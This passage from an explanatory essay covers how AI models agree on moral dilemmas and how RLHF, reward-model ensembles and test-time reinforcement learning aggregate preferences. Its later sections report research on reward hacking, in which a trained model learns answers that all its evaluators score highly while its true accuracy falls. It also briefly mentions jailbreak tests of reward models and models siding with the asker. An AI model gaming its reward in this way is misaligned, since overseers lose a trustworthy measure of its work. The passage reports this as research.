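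They converted the answers to a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured diversity by the variance of the answers to each question. The variance averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models imitating them. The philosophers' answers were typically about 0.25 from the average, or one step on a five-point scale, while the models' answers were typically 0.16 to 0.21 from it. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it imitated.

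The models also linked people's backgrounds too closely to their opinions. The strongest correlation between the two is 0.29 in the full survey, while the strongest in the models' answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. For example, specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reasoning, but in the models' answers the difference averaged 69 points.

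The models' answers to different questions were also more closely connected than the philosophers' answers were. Six underlying dimensions explained 28 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 22 percent in the philosophers' answers. The two groups also differed in which questions had linked answers. Across pairs of questions, the strength of the link in the models' answers correlated at no more than 0.16 with its strength in the philosophers' answers. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because 81 percent of the philosophers' answers were missing.

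The test may understate the diversity of views that the models would predict among philosophers. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to zero, so each imitation gave roughly the model's single best guess. Suppose 70 percent of philosophers of every background accept some view. A well-informed model would then answer "accept" all 277 times and show no diversity. Best guesses also exaggerate links between views and traits such as specialty. If 60 percent of specialists and 35 percent of other philosophers hold a view, the best guess assigns it to every specialist and nobody else, which turns a 25-point difference into a 100-point one. Repeating the test at a higher temperature, as Shi and Haupt suggest, or asking the models for probabilities would show how much of the artificial consensus remains.

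Simulated groups can still get the average opinion right. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated physicists and philosophers of science with real ones on 30 statements, and the simulated and real groups gave very similar average ratings. But counting 277 simulated philosophers as 277 voters would produce a much more lopsided vote than the real philosophers would give.

### Dilemmas on which people disagree

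*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of 32 human verdicts. The researchers had a model retell each story so that the tested models would be less likely to recognize it, then collected as many verdicts from each model as there were from people.

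The share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points for GPT models, 28 for Claude models and 22 for a panel that drew on all the models. The gap was small where people nearly all agreed. Where people were evenly split, it rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models tended to give one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

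Much of this increase follows from arithmetic. A model that always sided with the human majority would differ from people by 5 points where 95 percent of them agree, and by 45 points where 55 percent agree. One thoughtful person asked 32 times would show the same pattern. So 32 runs of a model cannot stand in for 32 people, but the result doesn't show that models judge difficult dilemmas badly.

Models can also identify contested questions if the answer options allow it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) allowed the answer "hard to say", and every model chose it more often on questions where three human annotators had disagreed.

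Models differ from people more in the reasons they give than in their verdicts. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in each explanation into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 82 percent of all mentions by models but 35 percent of those by people. Autonomy accounted for 22 percent of models' mentions and 6 percent of people's.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts and reasons that people and models gave on 500 short cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of three human annotators on 88 to 89 percent of the cases. The annotators agreed with each other 88 percent of the time, and the models agreed with each other 91 percent of the time. Models can match people less closely on harder material. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), they agreed with people's quick votes on 62 to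 88 percent of 100 dilemmas. In the 500-case study, annotators and models could name several principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, to explain why an act was wrong. The overlap between two explanations, measured as the number of principles both named divided by the number at least one named, averaged 0.69 between two models, 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a model and a person.

In one case, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth because "I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, so counting verdicts would show full agreement, but the reasons differed. Two of the three annotators called the excuse irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. The models condemned the theft, which is a fair response to the story but doesn't address whether theft excuses someone from a toll.

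Models also overlook the same considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examined 100 dilemmas in which people had raised many points that models seemed to miss. For every model, the points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit than the points that only the model raised. Adding more models to a panel is unlikely to add the missing points.

### Repeating and rewording the question

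Even when a model gives the same verdict again and again, that verdict may depend on how the dilemma is worded. To measure how often it does, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They then edited the stories without changing the underlying conflict. Minor edits removed a sentence, or changed or added a trivial detail. Other edits retold the story from a different point of view, such as the third person.

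They also changed the instructions but not the story. One version asked for an explanation before the verdict, and another moved the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing directions a model receives before a conversation. A third gave the model only the story, and a separate model inferred a verdict from its reply. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed. The "Repeated" column shows the percentage of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all produce the same verdict.

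| Model | Repeated | Minor edit | Point of view | Explanation first | System prompt | Story only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 39.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 19.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 69.0 |

Minor edits changed verdicts little more often than chance, but a new point of view changed about a quarter of them. Instructions probably have less effect on a typical dilemma than the last three columns suggest. Those columns are based on 100 dilemmas that represent each kind of verdict equally, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The final column also includes mistakes in inferring verdicts from free-form advice.

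Replacing a single sentence can change a model's verdict. In one story, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", all three blamed him.

Sampling a model repeatedly gives some information about how stable its verdict is. If the verdict varies from run to run, the dilemma is probably near the boundary between verdicts, and rewording is more likely to change the result. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimate that an edit to the story had a 35 to 55 percent chance of changing the verdict where a model's runs often disagreed, and still a 15 to 25 percent chance where they almost always agreed.

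Repeated runs with one wording can't reveal this second kind of instability. Suppose a model's answer is that moving the ventilator is permissible in 95 percent of runs with half of all reasonable wordings, and in 5 percent of runs with the other half. Over all wordings, the answer is yes half the time, but 10,000 runs with one wording would make the model look almost certain. The correlation between runs that share a randomly chosen wording is 0.81, so by the formula for the effective number of voters, those 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 1.2 runs with separate wordings. The hospital would learn more by trying 100 wordings once each.

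Inconsistency also limits a model's competence, as it does for people. If 24 percent of a model's verdicts change with the point of view, it is right at most 88 percent of the time on average.

### Four explanations of agreement

Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Either stage could make models agree. Models might also agree because they tend to give whatever answer seems expected, or because good reasoning leads them to the same conclusion. Each of these explanations leads to different predictions.

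| Explanation | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Shared texts | Base models already agree, and models that learned from very different texts do not |
| Similar post-training | Base models disagree, and post-training moves them toward the same answers |
| Predicting the expected answer | Agreement is strongest on famous cases, and verdicts follow hints about what the reader expects |
| Good reasoning | Agreement grows with more reasoning, extends to unfamiliar cases and survives differences in training |

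Some direct evidence points to post-training as a cause of agreement between models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their questionnaire about the world to Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The base model rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do. The post-trained version gave significantly lower ratings, close to those of the eight other models. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harmful requests may come to describe the world as more dangerous. Shi and Haupt also found that diversity fell when they gave a small model extra training that rewarded real philosophers' answers over the opposite ones. Its variance dropped from 0.042 to 0.028, although the philosophers disagreed with each other. Each result concerns only one model, and neither shows that base models from different companies disagree about ethics. A better test would give the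 same dilemmas to several base models and their post-trained versions, and compare the spread of answers in each group.

Huang and colleagues also credit post-training for the nearly identical profiles of American and Chinese models. But a comparison of finished models can't separate the effect of post-training from that of shared texts, since developers in both countries draw on much of the same internet. Models may also learn from text that other models wrote. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) mention both possibilities in *Artificial Hivemind*. They asked 25 models for 50 answers each to open-ended requests. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the answers fell into two main clusters, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. People might also think of a river first, and the study has no comparable human answers. But it shows that models can converge when there is no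 correct answer for good reasoning to find, as they did with random strings of characters.

The evidence that models predict expected answers is mixed. Neuman and colleagues warn that famous dilemmas may trigger well-rehearsed summaries. *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey*, an informal test of five older models, practically invited such summaries by asking how the models would answer "if you had opinions". The unanimous verdict on the stolen drug fits this explanation, but the agreement could also come from the one-sided story, which has a greedy seller and no legal alternative. The models' preference for vegetarianism fits less well, because a model that predicted philosophers' answers would be nearly undecided about eating meat. The models could still be predicting what people expect a cautious AI assistant to say.

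Evidence for good reasoning is the hardest to find. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before they answer, and changes still altered 19 percent of their verdicts. The models agreed on 25 percent of dilemmas where the reasoning traces contained a lot of rechecking, compared with 82 percent where there was none. Difficult dilemmas lead to both rechecking and disagreement, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes models disagree. To test that, we would have to give models more or less time on the same dilemmas and see whether they agreed more with the extra time.

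How much weight a unanimous panel deserves depends on why we think its models agree. Suppose models are right 90 percent of the time when they agree through good reasoning, and half the time when they agree for any other reason. If we think there is a one in four chance that good reasoning explains the agreement, our confidence in the verdict should be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60. Adding more models with the same training would not raise that confidence.

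### Why the models might still be right

Agreement that comes from a shared cause can still be correct. Students who learn from the same textbook agree about evolution, and the textbook is right. If human writing contains good moral arguments, models could learn those arguments from it, which would explain both why they agree and why they are right. The number of models that agree would then add little evidence, but the arguments could still be a reason to trust the verdict.

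Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI could make progress on questions whose answers nobody can check directly. People know many things of this kind, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. The essay argues that people also know the answers to some difficult philosophical questions, even though others disagree. If people can learn to judge such questions well, perhaps models can too, but this analogy doesn't show which of the models' current verdicts are knowledge.

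Models might have an advantage over people because they have less at stake. Someone who enjoys eating lobster has a motive to doubt that lobsters suffer, and a model doesn't. If self-interest keeps many philosophers from condemning meat-eating, the models' verdict against it could correct for that bias. It could also reflect the views of the people who wrote or rated the models' training material. Researchers could test this by comparing models' and people's answers to questions on which people have a lot to lose, and to similar questions on which they don't. If the answers differed only on the first kind, self-interest would be the better explanation.

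Even so, models are not impartial. In the lifeboat dilemma, Claude and Gemini offered to sacrifice themselves, while Grok assumed it would keep its place. Neuman and colleagues attribute such answers to the role a model adopts in a conversation, not to lasting interests. In practice, models may also favor whoever is asking. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38 percent to 9 percent when the models received only the story. Many replies offered support and advice instead of a judgment.

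The best evidence that models reason well about ethics would be a model that rejected a moral error in its training texts. Researchers could train models only on texts from a society that accepted slavery, leave out abolitionist writing, and test whether longer reasoning led the models to condemn slavery. If several did, for reasons absent from those texts, neither shared texts nor a habit of giving the expected answer would easily explain the result.

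## Combining human and model preferences in AI training

Post-training, which may explain part of the agreement between models, itself combines verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask many people which of two answers is better, turn their choices into a score for every answer, and train the model to write answers that score high. So an aggregation rule has already shaped a model's answer about the ventilator before anyone samples it or puts the model on a panel.

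### How comparisons become scores

Suppose raters compare three answers to the question of whether the doctors may move the ventilator. Answer A says they may, B explains both sides without choosing, and C says they may not. Each rater sees two answers at a time and picks the better one.

The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, including answers that nobody has compared. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater's probability of preferring answer y to answer z depends only on their scores, r(y) and r(z):

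P(y preferred to z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)))

Here exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95 percent. The fitted scores are those that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Finally, the developer trains the language model toward high scores. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its original behavior. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with ideal training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

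original probability × exp(k × score)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose 60 percent of raters rank A over B over C, 40 percent rank B over C over A, and the developer compares all pairs equally often. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to zero.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
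| A (they may) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B (both sides) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C (they may not) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B, the same share prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. No set of scores can match all three comparisons. The best-fitting scores rank B highest because every rater prefers it to C, and the fitted model predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer A to B.

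The ranking by fitted scores is the same as the ranking in the "Average" column, which is a version of the Borda count. Under this method, proposed by the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda in 1770, an answer gets one point from each voter for every answer that voter ranks below it. Its total therefore depends on how often it wins against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the choices of people who disagree ranks answers by their Borda count. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

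Training then magnifies the difference in scores. If the original model gave the three answers equally often, training with k = 1 would make it give B 51 percent of the time, A 38 percent and C 11 percent. With k = 10, it would give B more than 95 percent of the time. A divided group of raters can thus produce a model that almost always gives the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe research on this effect, which is called "preference collapse".

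The Borda count tends to favor answers that few people dislike. Nobody ranks B last, so it beats A, which a majority likes best but a large minority likes least. Halpern and colleagues mention the criticism that this rewards blandness. They also report that many developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. The rule then counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, and A would come first. An apparently technical decision about cleaning data can therefore determine whether a model takes a side on an ethical question.

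A rater who prefers B may also think that the doctors are clearly permitted to move the ventilator, but that an AI assistant should not say so. The comparison doesn't separate a verdict about the ventilator from one about how assistants should behave. Even if every rater were highly competent in medical ethics, we could not infer what they think is right from the scores alone.

### What comparisons leave out

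Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for students from low-income families. Suppose the information inconveniences each of the 80 percent who are well off by 1 unit and benefits each of the others by 20 units. The average user gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units from it, but users prefer the answer without it in 80 percent of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

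Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores do give that ranking if people's disagreement has the same form and spread around every answer's average. That may be roughly true of small differences in taste. It is much less plausible for moral questions on which one group has far more at stake than another. But the researchers warn against always giving strong preferences more weight, since the most extreme preferences may be dangerous.

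Raters can also influence the scores by misreporting their preferences. In the ventilator example, supporters of A could pretend to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a fifth of all raters did this, A would overtake B without anyone changing their mind about A.

The ranking depends on which other answers the raters see. Without C, they would compare only A and B, and A would get the higher score. Condorcet made this objection to Borda's method. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young 1994) retells an example in which 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Paul wins the Borda count because he does better against Jack than Peter does. Condorcet complained that the method compares Peter with Paul using irrelevant votes about Jack.

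Language models make this problem worse because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the raters see four wordings of A instead of one, and are indifferent between them. Each version of A then wins 54 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 52 percent, so A comes first. The result has changed only because the model wrote A more often, since people's opinions stayed the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

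### Mistaken about one truth, or different in their values

Young distinguishes two views of why voters disagree. On what he calls the rationalist view, there is a correct ranking and people sometimes misjudge it, so the aim is to find the ranking most likely to be correct. On the relativist view, people have different values, and the aim is a fair compromise. The usual method of training a reward model treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors, which fits the rationalist view.

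Condorcet showed how to look for the most likely ranking. In one of his examples, 60 voters compare three options, which Young turns into policies for reducing crime: (a) hire more police, (b) lengthen prison sentences, and (c) train former prisoners for work. 33 voters prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c, and 35 prefer c to a. Suppose each judgment is independent and has the same probability p, above one half, of being correct. If a ranking is correct, each vote that agrees with it contributes a factor of p to the probability of these votes, and each other vote contributes 1 − p. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most votes. The ranking b, c, a agrees with 42 + 27 + 35 = 104 of the 180 votes, more than any other.

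The option at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the option most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, corrects Condorcet on this point and finds that Borda's rule is sometimes the better guide to the best option. In the ventilator example, suppose six of ten raters rank A, B, C and four rank B, C, A. The most likely ranking is A, B, C, but B comes first in two fairly likely rankings, while A comes first in one likely ranking and one very unlikely one. If all rankings seemed equally probable beforehand, B is more likely than A to be the best option when p is below about 0.55, and A is more likely when p is higher. With 100 raters in the same proportions, the threshold falls to about 0.505.

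The best estimate also depends on how people make mistakes. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) find that the Borda count always picks the most likely winner or ranking under some pattern of independent errors. With three options, one such pattern is that each voter ranks the truly best option first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. Under this pattern, the votes of the same ten raters as before make B four times as likely as A to be the best answer. Under Condorcet's pattern, with p well above 0.55, the same votes favor A. To choose between these patterns, we would need to know how often raters put the best answer second or last, which we can't observe without an answer key.

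Some popular voting rules do not give the best estimate of the right option under any pattern of independent errors. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Suppose that in a group of 13, six people put Y first, four put X first, and three put Z first and X second. Instant runoff removes Z, and X beats Y by seven to six. In a second group of 13, Y and Z swap places, so X wins again. But if the two groups vote together, X has eight first places and Y and Z have nine each, so instant runoff removes X first. If errors are independent and each group's votes support X most strongly, their combined votes should too. Conitzer and Sandholm use conflicts of this kind to rule out instant runoff as an estimate of the best option. They also show that if errors need not be independent, every voting rule is a best estimate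 under some pattern of errors, so meeting that looser standard is no reason to favor a rule.

If raters differ in their values and no answer is correct independently of those values, Condorcet's theorem does not apply, and adding raters only shows more precisely what people want. A moral realist could reply that people with different values are all observing one moral truth, some of them badly. But then many of their errors would have common causes, such as upbringing and culture.

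We can't tell from the voting rule alone whether its result is the raters' best estimate of the truth or a compromise between their values. The most likely ranking in Condorcet's model is also the one that disagrees with the voters' rankings on the fewest pairs in total, which makes it a natural compromise. Young considers this a point in the rule's favor. But it also allows a developer to apply the same formula to the same data and describe the result either way.

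### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

In the crime example, one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a, even though each voter may be consistent. A reward model can't represent this cycle, because if a scores higher than b and b scores higher than c, then a must score higher than c. Fitting the scores therefore drops at least one of the majority preferences, and other rules for combining votes drop different ones.

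Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Answer A beats answer B by 12 votes to 11, B beats answer C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. C wins the Borda count, and A wins an instant runoff. B wins under ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B. The same votes therefore produce a different winner under each of these well-known rules.

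Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only rules for combining rankings that meet three conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. First, the rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking. Second, if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must also put A above B. Third, the collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of C. The Bradley-Terry model does not meet the third condition, as the ventilator example showed when removing C moved A ahead of B.

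A real reward model can even violate unanimity. It computes scores from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for each answer. Suppose its only feature is length. If longer answers win most comparisons, it will score them higher, even in the one pair where every rater prefers the shorter answer. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that this can also happen with many features, because correcting the ranking of one pair can worsen the fit on many others. Real reward models use far richer features, so the proofs don't show how often this happens in practice.

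Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose an aggregation rule instead of accepting whichever one the training method implies. In one proposal, a jury ranks each set of answers and a voting rule combines the rankings before developers train a reward model. In another, a model predicts how a representative sample of the population would rate each answer, and a formula combines the predicted ratings. A chatbot could also list several typical answers to a contested question, or different groups could have their own systems. These proposals would make it easier to see and criticize how a developer treats disagreement, but they would not show that the winning answer is morally correct. The predicted ratings might also vary much less than people's real ones, as they did when models imitated philosophers.

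Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in pairwise comparisons, without giving each answer a score. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the method always gives that answer, so in the first ventilator example it would give A. With the 23 voters, it would give A 27 percent of the time, B 64 percent and C 9 percent. That is a reasonable way to divide a chatbot's answers between competing tastes, but on a moral question with one correct answer, it would give some users a wrong verdict because the raters disagreed.

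### How far the trained model can depart from people's interests

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how badly training can serve people on average. It assumes that each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that people usually choose the answer that benefits them more but make more mistakes when the difference is small. The number β measures how reliably they notice differences. At β = 5, someone picks the better answer 99 percent of the time if the benefits differ by 1, and 62 percent of the time if they differ by 0.1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers.

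Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose about 20 percent of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while everyone else gets 0.1 from each of the other answers and nothing from A. At β = 5, A then wins half of its comparisons with every rival, and so does each of the rivals, so the data make all the answers look equally good. Yet A gives an average benefit of 0.20 and the others give 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

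(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Nash learning achieves this limit. For RLHF without the penalty that keeps a model near its original behavior, they prove only that distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4, and that its worst case is strictly worse than that of Nash learning.

With the penalty, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the developer chooses the pairs in certain ways. The problem arises when raters mostly compare answers with one that the model almost never gives. The fitted scores then depend largely on that rare answer and can rank the two answers the model does give in the wrong order. The penalty prevents the model from switching to the rare answer, even if that answer is the best of the three, so training pushes the model toward the worse of the other two.

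These are worst cases, not measurements of actual chatbots. The most practical lesson may be that developers should ask each rater for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between two strong opposing preferences. On the ventilator question, people in the first population think the choice hardly matters, while people in the second think a serious wrong is at stake. High average benefit would still be only one possible moral standard, as it is in the theorems in which voters answer about themselves.

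### Who sets the target

Developers decide what raters should look for. In a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful and honest answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52 percent of cases, the model trained on harmlessness in 4 percent, and the combined model in 25 percent. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognizing the more helpful answer. Combining the two sets of judgments therefore settled a conflict between two values by a rule that no one had explicitly chosen.

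The researchers then trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range was wider when the data mixed the two aims. Choosing answers by the low end of the range made the harmful answer win less often with one such model, in 13 percent of jailbreaks, without making the model worse at recognizing helpful answers. On an ethical question, a wide range could show that raters disagree, which a single score hides. But choosing by the low end favors answers that offend nobody, so it could again reward answers that avoid taking a side.

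Written principles can replace many of the human comparisons. Conitzer and colleagues describe Constitutional AI, a method from 2022 in which people write a list of principles called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it in light of a principle and revises it, often several times, and the developer trains the model on the final version. A feedback model then receives some of the principles and two answers, and gives a probability that each is better. The developer uses these probabilities to train a reward model. The method's creators said they chose their first principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research. Conitzer and colleagues call for a more principled approach, and cite as examples later projects by Anthropic and OpenAI, including Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write the principles.

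A constitution lets people outside the company read and criticize the values that a model is supposed to follow, which they can hardly do with thousands of anonymous comparisons. But principles can conflict. Suppose one principle is to prefer answers that protect patients already receiving care, and another is to prefer answers that save more lives. The feedback model has to weigh them in the ventilator case, and how it does so affects every label it produces. If it prefers A to B with probability 0.9, the fitted scores favor A by odds of 9 to 1. Training with k = 2 raises those odds to 81 to 1 if the original model gave the two answers equally often. Collecting more of these labels would only measure one model's interpretation more precisely.

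Public votes on principles don't remove the problem either. As with the lobsters, majorities could approve each principle separately even though most people would reject what the principles imply together. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that raters could justify their rankings by rating how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list. A system could then learn separately how to judge answers by each principle and how to combine those judgments. This would resemble a premise vote and would at least show whether people disagree about what a principle requires or about how much it matters.

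### Several reward models instead of one

A model in training may find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. If each reward model has its own weaknesses, averaging the scores of several should make such answers harder to find. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this with two kinds of ensembles, or groups of reward models. Members of the first kind shared their first stage of training and differed only later, while members of the second differed from the start. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several examples of it, because their members shared some errors.

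A later experiment had the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems, using the judgments of several evaluator models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator. Using several evaluators made the scores smoother, but the model had apparently learned ways of answering that all of them rated highly.

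Shared errors do more damage here than in an ordinary vote, because training searches for answers with high scores. Suppose an answer's score from one reward model is the sum of its true quality, an error that all the reward models share, and an error specific to that model, and that these three parts are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. On average, only a third of a high score from one reward model then reflects quality. Averaging the scores of ten reward models raises the share to 48 percent, and adding more can never raise it above half. A higher score still means a better answer on average in this calculation, but in the arithmetic experiment higher scores eventually meant worse answers, presumably because training led to kinds of answers that the evaluators misjudged.

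The researchers noticed the decline because arithmetic problems have known answers. On the ventilator question, all the reward models might overrate answers that sound compassionate or mention both sides. Training would then produce more such answers and the scores would rise, but the developer would have no measure of accuracy with which to detect the problem.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

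Self-consistency uses a model's most common answer without changing the model. Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in 2025, goes further and uses that answer to train it. As *TTVS* (2026) describes the reward, the model answers a question N times and each sample gets

reward = 1 if its answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

Training then makes rewarded answers more likely. This needs no answer key, so someone could easily apply it to questions in ethics.

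Suppose 60 percent of a model's sampled answers are "yes, the doctors may move the ventilator", and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. After five rounds the odds of "yes" rise from 1.5 to 48, or 98 percent of answers, although the training has added no information about ventilators or patients. If the first majority comes from only three samples, there is a 35 percent chance that it is "no", and the first round then makes "no" more likely. Chance results in early rounds can therefore have a lasting effect, much as early draws did in the urn example.

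If each majority comes from a large sample and training on one question doesn't affect the others, a single answer from the trained model becomes as accurate as a majority vote over unlimited answers from the original. Accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.80 on the earlier set of mostly easy questions, but fall from 0.60 to 0.40 on the mostly misleading set. The method improves the model on questions it usually gets right and makes its mistakes permanent on the rest.

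Experiments in mathematics show that training a model on its own majority answers can reinforce its mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer was wrong much more often on harder problems. Rewarding a wrong majority makes it larger in the next round, so the correct answer becomes rarer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on its own answers to the 2025 AIME problems, where nearly all its majority answers were wrong. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose toward 100 percent, while the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing more samples made the majority answer more stable, but it can't correct the majority when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

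*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews remedies such as checking answers with external tools, giving confident answers more weight and adjusting problem difficulty, but criticizes them for overlooking how the majority answers deteriorate during training. External tools are the most promising remedy because they add information that the model's votes do not contain. They can check a calculation of the patients' chances of survival, but not whether those chances justify taking the machine away from the first patient.

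Training a model on its own majority answers also removes a useful sign that a verdict is unstable. A model that answers yes in 60 of 100 runs before training may answer yes in 98 of 100 afterwards. A hospital that saw only the later figure could not tell that the near-unanimity came from rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer.

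## Discussion, weighting and rules that can overrule the majority

If a shared error produced the 62 yes votes or the 91 yes runs on the ventilator question, collecting more votes or runs would only repeat the error. To correct it, the hospital needs information that the verdicts do not contain. Discussion can supply some, because people who explain their verdicts pass on evidence and arguments that others may not have considered.

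### What discussion adds and removes

Suppose three members of an ethics committee each know one consideration that the others don't, and each consideration independently points to the right answer with probability 0.7. If they vote separately, the majority is right with probability 0.784. If they first share what they know, each member can weigh all three considerations, which raises individual accuracy from 0.7 to 0.784. But their verdicts are then identical rather than independent, so the majority's accuracy stays at 0.784.

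Discussion helps a group if some considerations are stronger than others and the members can tell which. In the earlier example of an expert with two weaker colleagues, voting gave a correct majority with probability 0.792. If the colleagues recognize the expert's better argument, the group is right as often as the expert, with probability 0.9. But members may follow whoever speaks best. Nine independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6 have a correct majority with probability 0.73. If they all adopt the verdict of a persuasive colleague who is right with probability 0.65, the group's accuracy falls to 0.65, even though almost every member becomes more accurate.

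According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion should improve judgments in most cases because people then base their verdicts on more sources, but misleading evidence spreads in the same way. Discussion can help most when group members differ, since people who already know the same arguments have little to tell each other.

### When people discuss moral questions

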